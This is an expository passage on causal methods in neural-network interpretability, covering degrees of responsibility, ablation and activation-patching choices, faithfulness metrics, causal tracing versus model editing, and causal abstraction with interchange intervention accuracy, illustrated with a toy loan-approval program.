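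Engineers can read the degree as a measure of how well a system tolerates faults. If any one of three components is enough to meet a requirement and all three are working, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system can lose two of them. But the degree counts changes without accounting for how likely they are. It also needs a yes-or-no outcome, so a researcher would have to choose a cutoff before using it on a language model's scores.

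### Two rocks and one bottle

One way a cause can fail the but-for test is what philosophers call *overdetermination*, in which several sufficient causes act at once. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. Each throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, like the checks under rule A.

Now suppose Suzy's rock arrives first, and the bottle is already broken when Billy's gets there. This is *preemption*, in which one cause prevents another from taking effect. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, but most people would say that she broke it and Billy didn't.

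Ordinary code can also skip a backup check. Many programming languages evaluate `m1 OR m2` from left to right and stop as soon as the answer is certain. If the applicant passes the income check (`m1`), the program never runs the collateral check (`m2`). Overwriting `m1` with 0 doesn't change the decision, because the program then runs the collateral check, which the applicant passes. To show that the income check caused the approval, we overwrite `m1` with 0 and also keep the collateral check from running, as in the original run, and the program no longer approves the applicant.

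Suzy's degree of responsibility is less clear. Chockler and Halpern give her 1 if we can hold fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit, since this changes nothing that actually happened. But Billy's aim is perfect, so a case in which he throws, Suzy doesn't, and his rock misses may be too unreasonable to consider. If we rule it out, we have to imagine instead that Billy doesn't throw, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. Halpern accepts that verdicts can change with the model, and thinks people should argue about which model describes the world better, as they already do in court.

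### What single interventions miss

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that researchers who intervene on one component at a time will systematically miss overdetermined causes. For example, if two neurons can each push a third close to its maximum on their own, they are like the two checks under rule A. He classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

Mueller argues that missing a few components matters even when there are many to search, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the omissions would distort the overall picture. One could reply that a redundant component should still have some effect, since effects in a network are a matter of degree. But researchers usually discard components whose effects fall below a threshold, so they can still miss redundant ones.

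Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components do the same job, their effects usually add up, so each effect can still be measured. For example, the two MLPs in the year-completion task partly compensate for each other, but each has a clear effect alone.

Mueller raises a related problem about chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder didn't save the hiker. Similarly, a component can influence a second component that influences the output, and still have no effect on the output itself. In Pythia-70M, a small model, previous researchers had found a feature that helps continue numbered lists, but their circuit didn't show where the feature came from. Mueller measured effects on the feature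 instead of on the model's answer, and found features earlier in the model that detect numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists.

### From image regions to attention heads

Finding every cause would require testing combinations of components. Deciding whether one variable caused an outcome is NP-complete even when every variable is yes-or-no, so no known method stays fast as the model grows. Computing a degree of responsibility is at least as hard.

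Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, approximate the degree of responsibility of each part of a picture for a classifier's answer. They divide the picture into four regions, cover every combination of regions with a background colour, and record which combinations change the answer. They then divide only the regions that matter into four again, and average the results over 50 starting divisions. Skipping the other regions keeps the number of tests manageable, but the method can then miss an important pixel in a region that seems unimportant.

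They tested the method on photographs after hiding part of the object. More than 60% of its explanations avoided the obstruction completely, almost 20 percentage points more than the next best method. On a set of ordinary images, the method located the right object 72.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the best competitor.

In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues simulate a car that a neural network steers around obstacles. For each crash, they look for the smallest set of obstacles that still makes the car hit the same one. An exhaustive search tries every combination of the obstacles the car observed. Their faster method first removes obstacles at random in 200 simulations to estimate each one's degree of responsibility, then searches among the most responsible ones. The table gives the median number of simulations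 across 32 crashes.

| Obstacles on the track | Exhaustive search | Search guided by responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 |

The guided search found an explanation of the smallest possible size every time, but it saved work only when there were many obstacles.

These methods treat the neural network as a black box and change only its inputs. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) also works with inputs, and uses a later version of Halpern's definition that holds other variables only at their actual values. Albantakis and colleagues analyse elements inside a network and consider all its alternative states instead of a single contingency. However, their examples are small systems such as logic gates and a toy image classifier.

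In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) apply part of the theory to the internals of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They noise a set of attention heads and hold some later heads at their values from the clean run so they can't compensate. They call the fixed heads *witnesses* (unrelated to the witnesses in proxy detection). Fixing every later head would give the direct effect that Wang and colleagues measured with path patching.

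In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, the main name-mover heads scored 0.14 without witnesses and their backups scored 0.74. With witnesses, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The scores without witnesses fit poorly with Mueller's expectation that, in a case of preemption, ablation would find the main component and miss the backup.

Nobody knows in advance which heads to fix, so the method averages over many random choices. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) takes a similar approach and proves that its verdicts match Halpern's under a suitable choice of probabilities. Averaging still requires too many runs in a large model, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues train a program to find sets of heads that score highly. The program starts with large sets, which reveal joint effects, then moves to smaller ones, which help separate the effects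 of individual heads.

On five tasks in three models, removing the heads the program chose damaged the target task more than removing those chosen by gradient-based methods, even after subtracting the damage to other tasks. The program also did at least as well as noising each head exactly. The comparison is partly circular, since the program is trained to find sets of heads whose removal does damage. Fixing witnesses helped less in the other two models than in Qwen3-1.7B, because testing heads in sets already exposes some of the same effects. The program ranks heads but doesn't assign any head a degree of responsibility for a particular answer.

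### Responsibility and blame

Calculating a degree of responsibility assumes that the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern's *degree of blame* also depends on what someone believed before acting. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was.

Suppose Suzy thinks four situations are equally likely. Her degree of responsibility is 0 if the bottle is already broken, 1/2 if both rocks hit together, 1 if hers hits first (supposing Billy misses), and 1 if Billy doesn't throw. Her degree of blame is the average of these, 5/8, whatever actually happens.

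The same calculation works for the people behind a lending program. Suppose an engineer disables the income check so that it always returns 1, and the lender approves a loan that turns out badly. The engineer expected the applicant to pass the collateral check, but thought rules A and B were equally likely. The disabled check's degree of responsibility is 1/2 under rule A and 1 under rule B, so the engineer's degree of blame for the approval is the average, 3/4. Reading the source code would show which rule the lender used, and therefore the check's actual degree of responsibility, but the engineer's degree of blame would still be 3/4 because it depends on what the engineer believed at the time.

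A court might instead use the beliefs a person ought to have had. For the doctor whose treatment killed a patient, this could raise the degree of blame from 0 to a high value. Chockler and Halpern leave that choice to the lawyers. Their definitions also ignore a person's intentions and other options. In their example, President Truman was clearly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Judging whether his decision was wrong would also require knowing what else he could have done, and what would have happened if he had.

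## How much does a score depend on the experimenter's choices?

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads outside their name-completion circuit, the circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit in the same model, but ablated individual connections instead of whole heads. The median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.

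### The replacement value

An experimenter who ablates a component has to replace its value with another, and the choice of replacement affects the score even in the lending program. Suppose the lender uses rule B, 99% of applicants pass the income check, and half pass the collateral check. The table shows how many decisions change if we overwrite `m1` for every applicant.

| Value written into `m1` | Decisions that change |
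|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% |
| another random applicant's result | 0.99% |
| 1 | 0.5% |

In all three cases, the approval line loses all information about whether this applicant passed the income check. But a 0 also means "failed", so the lender now refuses everyone with good collateral. Nearly all of the 49.5% comes from this false signal.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information *deletion* and the false signal *spoofing*. Spoofing can make a model process one input as if it were another. It can also conflict with information from other components and produce internal states that never occurred in training. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson replace the component C with the constant that does the least damage:

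$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,L\big(M(x \mid \mathrm{do}(C=a)),\; M(x)\big)\,\big]$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction and $L$ measures how far the altered prediction is from it. In the lending example, $a^*$ is 1. No replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage on average, because any such replacement is either a constant or a random choice among constants.

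In a neural network, researchers have to find the constant by training. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's average and adjusts it for up to 1,000 steps to minimise the model's prediction error on the task, rather than the distance from its original predictions. Two studies that both report "optimal ablation" may therefore have used different constants.

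Li and Janson compared the replacements for every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on name completion. For each replacement, the table gives the effect of the median component as a multiple of its effect under the optimal constant. It also shows how closely each ranking of components agrees with the ranking from a matched prompt, which is the same sentence with unrelated names.

| Replacement | Size of effect | Rank correlation with matched prompt |
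|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.590 |
| Value from a random prompt | 5.6 | 0.828 |
| Average over the task's prompts | 3.0 | 0.825 |
| Value from the matched prompt | 1.1 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0.907 |

The optimal constant has to give a smaller effect than zero, the average or a value from a random prompt, so only the size of the differences is informative. The rank correlations are better evidence for the method, if we accept matched prompts as the standard. But a matched prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the copied value can still contain useful information about the current input.

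The choice of replacement also affects how well a circuit scores. When Li and Janson used the optimal constant, the best circuit they found had 29% less error than Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit of the same size. With the other replacements, smaller circuits had 84% to 85% less error than the hand-built one. Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing had made the hand-built circuit look worse than it was.

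There may be no correct replacement value, because the choice partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny transformer that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries information about each character's position. Replacing its value with the one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both prompts, but replacing it with zeros removes the position information, and the model fails. For the name-completion circuit in GPT-2, they recommend zeros if the experimenter wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and averages if the experimenter takes that as given.

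### Random noise

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts, based on experiments in which they corrupted prompts with random noise. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts, but replaced the subject with a similar one, for example replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. The MLPs' measured effect had a peak in the middle layers that was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject. They don't conclude that noise exaggerates the peak, because replacing words sometimes gave the sharper peak on arithmetic tasks in another model. But the result weakens the evidence that facts are concentrated in those layers.

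Corrupting the input with noise can also make the important layers stand out less. Li and Janson corrupted the subject either with noise or with a trained constant, then restored five attention layers at a time at the end of the prompt. With the constant, the best group of layers recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average. With noise, the figures were 20.2% and 7.0%.

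### The quantity of interest

Researchers usually record either the probability of the right answer or the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. Zhang and Nanda found that probability can hide components that harm the model's performance. In their name-completion experiment, the corrupted prompt gave the originally correct name a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower that probability by at most 0.03, however much the head reduced the name's logit.

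A head counted as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. For negative effects, this meant −0.027 or lower. One of the two negative name movers had an effect of −0.022, so this threshold would have missed it. Logit difference detected both heads. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, the original name had a probability of 0.0005, and using probability as the metric detected neither head.

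The metric also affects which words seem to matter. In the experiment on facts, Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of MLPs at the subject's last token and divided the result by the sum for the subject's middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the last token matters more than the middle ones if we measure probability, and less if we measure logit difference.

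Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference. If a head raises the scores of all names equally, it doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John, and subtracting one score from the other removes its effect. This is a good reason to use logit difference when studying how the model chooses between two names, but a poor one when studying why it outputs a name at all.

### Heads, connections and prompts

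The order of the arithmetic can change a faithfulness score. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and 2. If we average first, both average 2.5, so the circuit's faithfulness is 100%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average, we get (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first.

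They also found that the circuit scored lower when they ablated the heads at every token rather than only at the positions the circuit leaves out. It scored higher on sentences that mention the repeated name first, and when they calculated the replacement averages from more prompts. Scores on individual prompts varied widely. A few reached tens of thousands of percent, because the score is divided by the full model's preference, which was close to zero on those prompts. The average score can therefore be good even when the circuit behaves differently from the model on many prompts.

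The score also depends on which words the experimenter corrupts. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of the repeated name, they detected at most one of the three name movers. When they changed the first mention of each name, they found all three with nearly every combination of corruption and metric. The similarity of the two prompts matters too, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that interaction grows with the distance between the prompts.

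Even an exact measurement of an effect on one pair of prompts can be a poor guide to the effect on another pair. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on name completion, and the effects varied widely between prompts of the same kind. They then drew 100 new samples from a fixed set of prompts and used each one to search for a circuit, for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters. They compared circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 60 have an index of 60/140, or 0.43.

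The circuits changed a lot between samples, and when the researchers rephrased the prompts or used a different search method. One reason is that a search has to set a cutoff score for including a connection, and a connection that scores just above the cutoff in one sample can score just below it in the next.

Different circuits can do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for circuits that copy a repeated sequence, using common tokens for some searches and rare ones for others. The 75 circuits they found contained different connections, even when repeated searches used equally common tokens. Yet connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a shared core of connections kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

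Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In these models, the tests found circuits that differed in both their connections and what they did. So a connection's absence from a circuit is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, because the search may have kept a substitute.

Their scores also depended on whether they kept only the connection the search had selected from a head or everything the head sends out. Keeping everything raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. But in Miller and colleagues' name-completion test, working with whole heads instead of connections lowered the score, so we can't correct for this choice by assuming that one method always scores higher.

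### Internal states that no input produces

Suppose the lender adds a line that refuses anyone whose log entry `m3` disagrees with the income check `m1`. In normal use the two values always agree, so the line has no effect. If we overwrite `m3` alone, they disagree and the program refuses the loan. The log entry does then affect the decision, but no real applicant was ever refused because of it. Checking each value separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because 0 and 1 are both normal values and only the combination is new.

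Grant, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. They call this harmless if later computations ignore the change, as they would in the lending program without the extra line, and pernicious if it activates a normally inactive pathway. As a partial remedy for interventions that researchers train, they add a penalty that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones.

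Zhang and Nanda found signs of this problem with random noise. On normal prompts, GPT-2's name mover heads give the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. Exchanging the names in the prompt preserved this pattern with the names' roles reversed, but after noise was added, the heads gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers' attention, recovered all of the original logit difference after an exchange of names, but only 49% after noise. The noise apparently disrupted the name movers as well as removing the information they needed.

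### The dormant-pathway dispute

Researchers who think a model stores some fact along a direction often swap only that direction between two runs:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the activations in the two runs and $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, argue that this can change a model's answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

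Their argument works in a version of the lending program where the applicant's score is m1 + 2·m4. Here `m4` is a manual override that nobody uses, so it is always 0. As before, `m3` copies `m1`, and nothing reads `m3`. We take an applicant who passes the income check and swap in values from one who fails, along a direction that gives equal weight to `m3` and `m4`.

| State | `m1` | `m3` | `m4` | Score |
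|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant who passes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Applicant who fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap only `m3` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Swap only `m4` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Swap the direction | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

Swapping the direction gives exactly the score of the applicant who fails, although `m1` still has its original value. The two applicants differ along this direction only because their log entries differ. But the swap spreads that difference equally over `m3` and `m4`, and the score depends on `m4`. In a normal run, neither `m3` nor `m4` carries any information about income to the score.

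This is a practical problem because researchers often train a direction to have the intended effect on the output, and training can find a combination like this one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda report examples in name completion and factual recall. They propose splitting a direction into the part that later computations use and the part that they don't use, then patching only the first part. In the lending program, that leaves `m4`, and the effect disappears. They don't reject the method in general, and they describe a direction for name completion that they consider genuine.

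Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under this definition, so the test can reject explanations that its inventors would accept. They also argue that the illusions found in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

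Both sides agree that the swap changes the output, but they disagree about when the change is evidence of how the model normally works and how often misleading directions occur in practice. The lending example is clear because `m4` never varies and nothing reads `m3`. A trained network may have few values that are completely constant or completely ignored, so the experimenter has to decide how little variation makes a pathway dormant. Until researchers agree on a threshold, it seems sensible to report the effects of both parts of a direction as well as the effect of the whole.

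### Sampling error

Some of the variation between studies is just luck in which prompts and interventions they happened to test. To put limits on this luck, Asiaee starts from the average over inputs and interventions that a score is meant to estimate:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim D,\; I\sim \Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,]$$

Here $D$ is the population of inputs, $\Pi$ is the population of interventions and $Y$ is the result of one test, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a patching study, $X$ is a pair of prompts, $I$ is the set of components to restore, and $Y$ is the share of the clean behaviour that returns. If the study always restores the same three heads, $\Pi$ contains one intervention. If it samples heads, $\Pi$ is the rule for choosing them, and the claim covers only heads chosen by that rule.

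If researchers decide in advance to run $n$ tests, the true average lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, this is 0.043. But researchers often look at the results as they arrive and stop when the results look convincing, which gives them many chances to be misled. Asiaee therefore uses *confidence sequences*, which divide the permitted 5% chance of error among all the times someone might look. After 2,000 tests, this widens the margin from 0.030 to 0.070. A version that takes account of how little the results vary reduced it to about 0.005 for name completion.

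Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. This would bias a simple average, so Asiaee weights each result by how often $\Pi$ would have chosen that intervention, divided by how often the researcher chose it. If an intervention should make up 1% of the tests but makes up 5%, each of its results counts a fifth as much. The researcher must set the sampling rule before seeing the next result and keep drawing a fixed share of tests from $\Pi$ so that no weight becomes too large.

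If we test all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and report the one with the highest score, that score is probably too high, because chance errors that raise a head's score also make us more likely to pick it. Weighting doesn't correct for this. The simplest correction divides the 5% chance of error by 144, which widens the margin for 1,000 tests per head from 0.043 to 0.066.

In Asiaee's experiments on a small image classifier, concentrating tests where earlier failures suggested more would occur kept the intervals valid but didn't save work. Certifying that a simplified version of the classifier was at least 90% faithful took a median of 3,800 tests this way, compared with 1,217 with ordinary sampling.

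The intervals cover only sampling error for the chosen score. When Asiaee swapped half the internal values at random, one simplified network scored 0.674 when judged by whether its predictions matched the original's, and 0.578 when judged by how far its probabilities differed from the original's. The intervals didn't overlap, so more tests wouldn't have removed the difference. The method also requires scores between 0 and 1, so Asiaee counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, which would hide the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found.

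### What a report has to state

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. The table lists the details needed to repeat a test, with those for Wang and colleagues' 87% result as an example.

| Choice | Name-completion circuit |
|---|---|
| Model and prompts | GPT-2 small; 15 sentence templates, with the names in either order |
| Unit of ablation | whole attention heads |
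| Components ablated | everything outside the circuit, during a clean run |
| Token positions | all except those the circuit specifies for each head |
| Replacement value | average at each position over sentences with three unrelated names, about seven per template |
| Quantity of interest | logit of the right name minus logit of the wrong one |
| Order of averaging | average for the circuit divided by average for the full model |

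A reader also needs to know how many prompts the researchers tested, how much the results varied between prompts, and whether they stopped early to judge how much the score would change if the experiment were repeated. If the researchers searched for the components, they should say how many candidates they compared and whether the interval accounts for that search. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the whole search on resampled prompts and reporting how much the circuit changes. Asiaee recommends repeating the evaluation with both weaker and stronger interventions.

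## Does a high score show what a component does?

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 chip from early home computers. In a simulation that reproduces all 3,510 of the chip's transistors, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and any one of the other 385 stopped one or two.

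A game is a list of instructions that the chip reads from memory. The chip's transistors carry out small operations, such as adding two bits, and none of them is dedicated to a particular game. A transistor could matter only for Donkey Kong because, of the three games, only Donkey Kong uses a certain operation while it starts. Another game that uses the same operation would need the transistor too, so it would be misleading to call it the Donkey Kong transistor.

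The experiment shows that a game depends on a transistor, but not what the transistor computes. Breaking either an adder or the clock could stop a game. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as one addition. Correlation also revealed little about what transistors compute. Some transistors switched on at rates that varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although the researchers knew that the ones they examined had no direct role in setting it.

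They also give a much higher standard, under which we understand a part when we can describe its inputs, its outputs and what it does in between accurately enough to replace it with an artificial part.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Researchers often check a claim about a component by altering the component and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Meng and colleagues did this when they rewrote facts by editing a middle MLP layer. They had identified that layer with *causal tracing*, their noise-and-restore experiment. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing predicts which layer is best to edit.

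Hase and colleagues used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers. They then replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method, for example making the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

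At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the prompt, which is almost the same task as tracing itself. Even then,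 editing the same early or middle layer for every fact worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing answers a different question from the one that matters for editing, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing measures where information about a fact passes through the model during a run, while someone editing the model wants to know where a change would best alter the answer. The same difference exists in the lending program, where rewriting the approval line can reverse any decision, whichever check the decision depended on. In a language model, an edit to one layer may override what several other layers contribute. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer originally held the fact.

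The noise used in tracing may also be part of the explanation, since Zhang and Nanda later found a much lower peak in the middle layers when they replaced the subject instead of adding noise to it. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results when they located facts by setting activations to zero. Their results also held in GPT-2 XL, but they tested only short English prompts about facts and no model larger than GPT-J.

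### Predicting the result of a swap

A stronger test of what a component does is to predict exactly which output a swap will produce. This is the idea behind *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. To test this, researchers:

1. write down the algorithm they think the network uses, with a named variable for each step;
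2. match one of the variables to a component of the network;
3. run the algorithm on one input, but give the variable the value it takes on a second input;
4. make the same swap in the network, by copying the component's activation from a run on the second input;
5. repeat this for many pairs of inputs and count how often the two outputs agree.

The share of pairs that agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA:

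$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbb{1}\Big[A\big(b\mid \mathrm{do}(X=X(s))\big)=N\big(b\mid \mathrm{do}(C=C(s))\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs, $b$ is the first input of a pair and $s$ is the second. $A$ is the algorithm's output, $N$ is the network's output, $X$ is the variable and $C$ is the component matched to it. The term in brackets counts as 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

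*MIB* illustrates this with the addition of two-digit numbers. The hypothesis is that a language model adds the way children learn to at school, by carrying the one. For 17 + 25, the units add to 12, so the algorithm writes 2, carries 1 and gets 42. For 30 + 47, it carries 0. If we run the algorithm on 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, the last digit is still 2, but the tens now add to 3, so the answer is 32. If some component of the model holds the carry, copying its activation from a run on 30 + 47 into a run on 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32 as well.

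Suppose we test a component on four pairs and get these results:

| First sum | Second sum | Carry before and after the swap | Algorithm's answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 | 30 + 47 | 1 → 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 30 + 47 | 17 + 25 | 0 → 1 | 87 | 87 |
| 17 + 25 | 38 + 14 | 1 → 1 | 42 | 42 |
| 12 + 34 | 19 + 52 | 0 → 1 | 56 | 46 |

The answers agree on three of the four pairs, so the IIA is 75%. A component with no influence on the answer would score 25%, because it would agree only on the third row, where the swap shouldn't change the answer. An IIA therefore means little unless we know what an irrelevant component would score on the same pairs.

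The choice of pairs also determines which hypotheses the test can separate. For example, a component that affects a model's answers to multiple-choice questions might hold the position of the right option or its letter. If every question labels its options A to D in order, both hypotheses predict the same result for every swap, so *MIB* includes questions with random letters. Suppose the right answer to one of these is the second option, labelled Q, and we copy the component's activation from it into a question with options A to D, where the right answer is D. The model should now answer B if the component holds the position, and Q if it holds the letter. Ordinary activation patching might find a large effect in both cases.

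Copying a whole activation vector often fails this test because the vector contains several variables and the swap moves them all. Researchers therefore look for a part of the vector that holds only one variable. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) rotates the vector, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back. It adjusts the rotation on training examples until the model's outputs match the algorithm's, then measures the IIA on new examples.

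### Many explanations for one network

A perfect IIA would be more convincing if only one algorithm could achieve it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this is the case on networks small enough to search almost completely. Their main example is a network that computes exclusive or, the rule used by the lender who approves applicants passing exactly one check. The network has two inputs, two layers of three neurons each, and one output.

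Even this rule can be computed in several ways. One program could check whether the applicant passed at least one test and then whether they passed both. Another could check whether they passed only the income test and then whether they passed only the collateral test. The two programs always make the same decision, but their intermediate steps are different.

Méloux and colleagues first tried every subset of the network and found 85 circuits, which are subsets that computed the rule perfectly with everything else removed. For each circuit, they then looked for sets of labels that were consistent with the neurons' activations, with each neuron labeled as a logic gate such as AND or OR. They found an average of 535.8 sets per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

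They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched their steps. They found 159 matches with an IIA of 100%, and each algorithm had at least one.

The problem got worse as the networks grew. When the researchers increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. These are undercounts because the researchers skipped the largest circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

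The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. If two neurons carry copies of the same value, both placements could be right. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly found circuits in language models that had different connections but did much the same thing. Exclusive or is also easy to explain in many ways, since it has only four combinations of inputs and two possible outputs. A richer task gives researchers more predictions to check. But the main result remains that two different algorithms passed the same test perfectly in the same network.

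One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If it helps us predict and control a network's behaviour, it may not matter that another explanation does this equally well. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This reply works better for an engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour than for an investigator who wants to know whether a lender's model really checked income.

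Researchers who want a single explanation could make the test stricter. Preferring the simplest one isn't enough, because many of the explanations were equally simple, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving any component out, and checking it against several kinds of evidence. They acknowledge that large language models might not have this problem, but think anyone who believes this should show why.

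### Mappings that supply the answer

The small networks in these experiments had many explanations even though the researchers used simple rules to match neurons to variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the matching rule, almost any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of almost any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

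- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite, as with all strings of text.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

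If a layer retains the whole input, a complicated enough mapping can compute from the activations what the algorithm would answer after a swap, then set the activations to values that make the network give that answer. The network and the algorithm then agree perfectly, but only because the mapping computed the algorithm's answer.

Sutter and colleagues found that a mapping can also learn to do this in practice. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a small neural network that can be run backwards. They tested Pythia language models on the name-completion task, with an algorithm whose single variable records which of the two names comes first in the second clause. Models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, but the mapping could still match the algorithm to them. The IIA was 100% for untrained models with random parameters.

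These untrained models don't satisfy the fifth assumption, so the experiment shows that the problem extends beyond the cases the proof covers. On another task, however, none of the mappings, including the flexible one, did better than about 50% for an algorithm that copies part of the input, probably because the mapping network was too small.

The most important qualification is that IIA on the test sentences was low in a further experiment where the training and test sentences used different names. This suggests that the mapping had learned how to handle particular names. The proof shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that it works on new inputs. Testing on new names, or on an untrained copy of the model, is therefore a good way to detect a mapping that supplies the answer itself.

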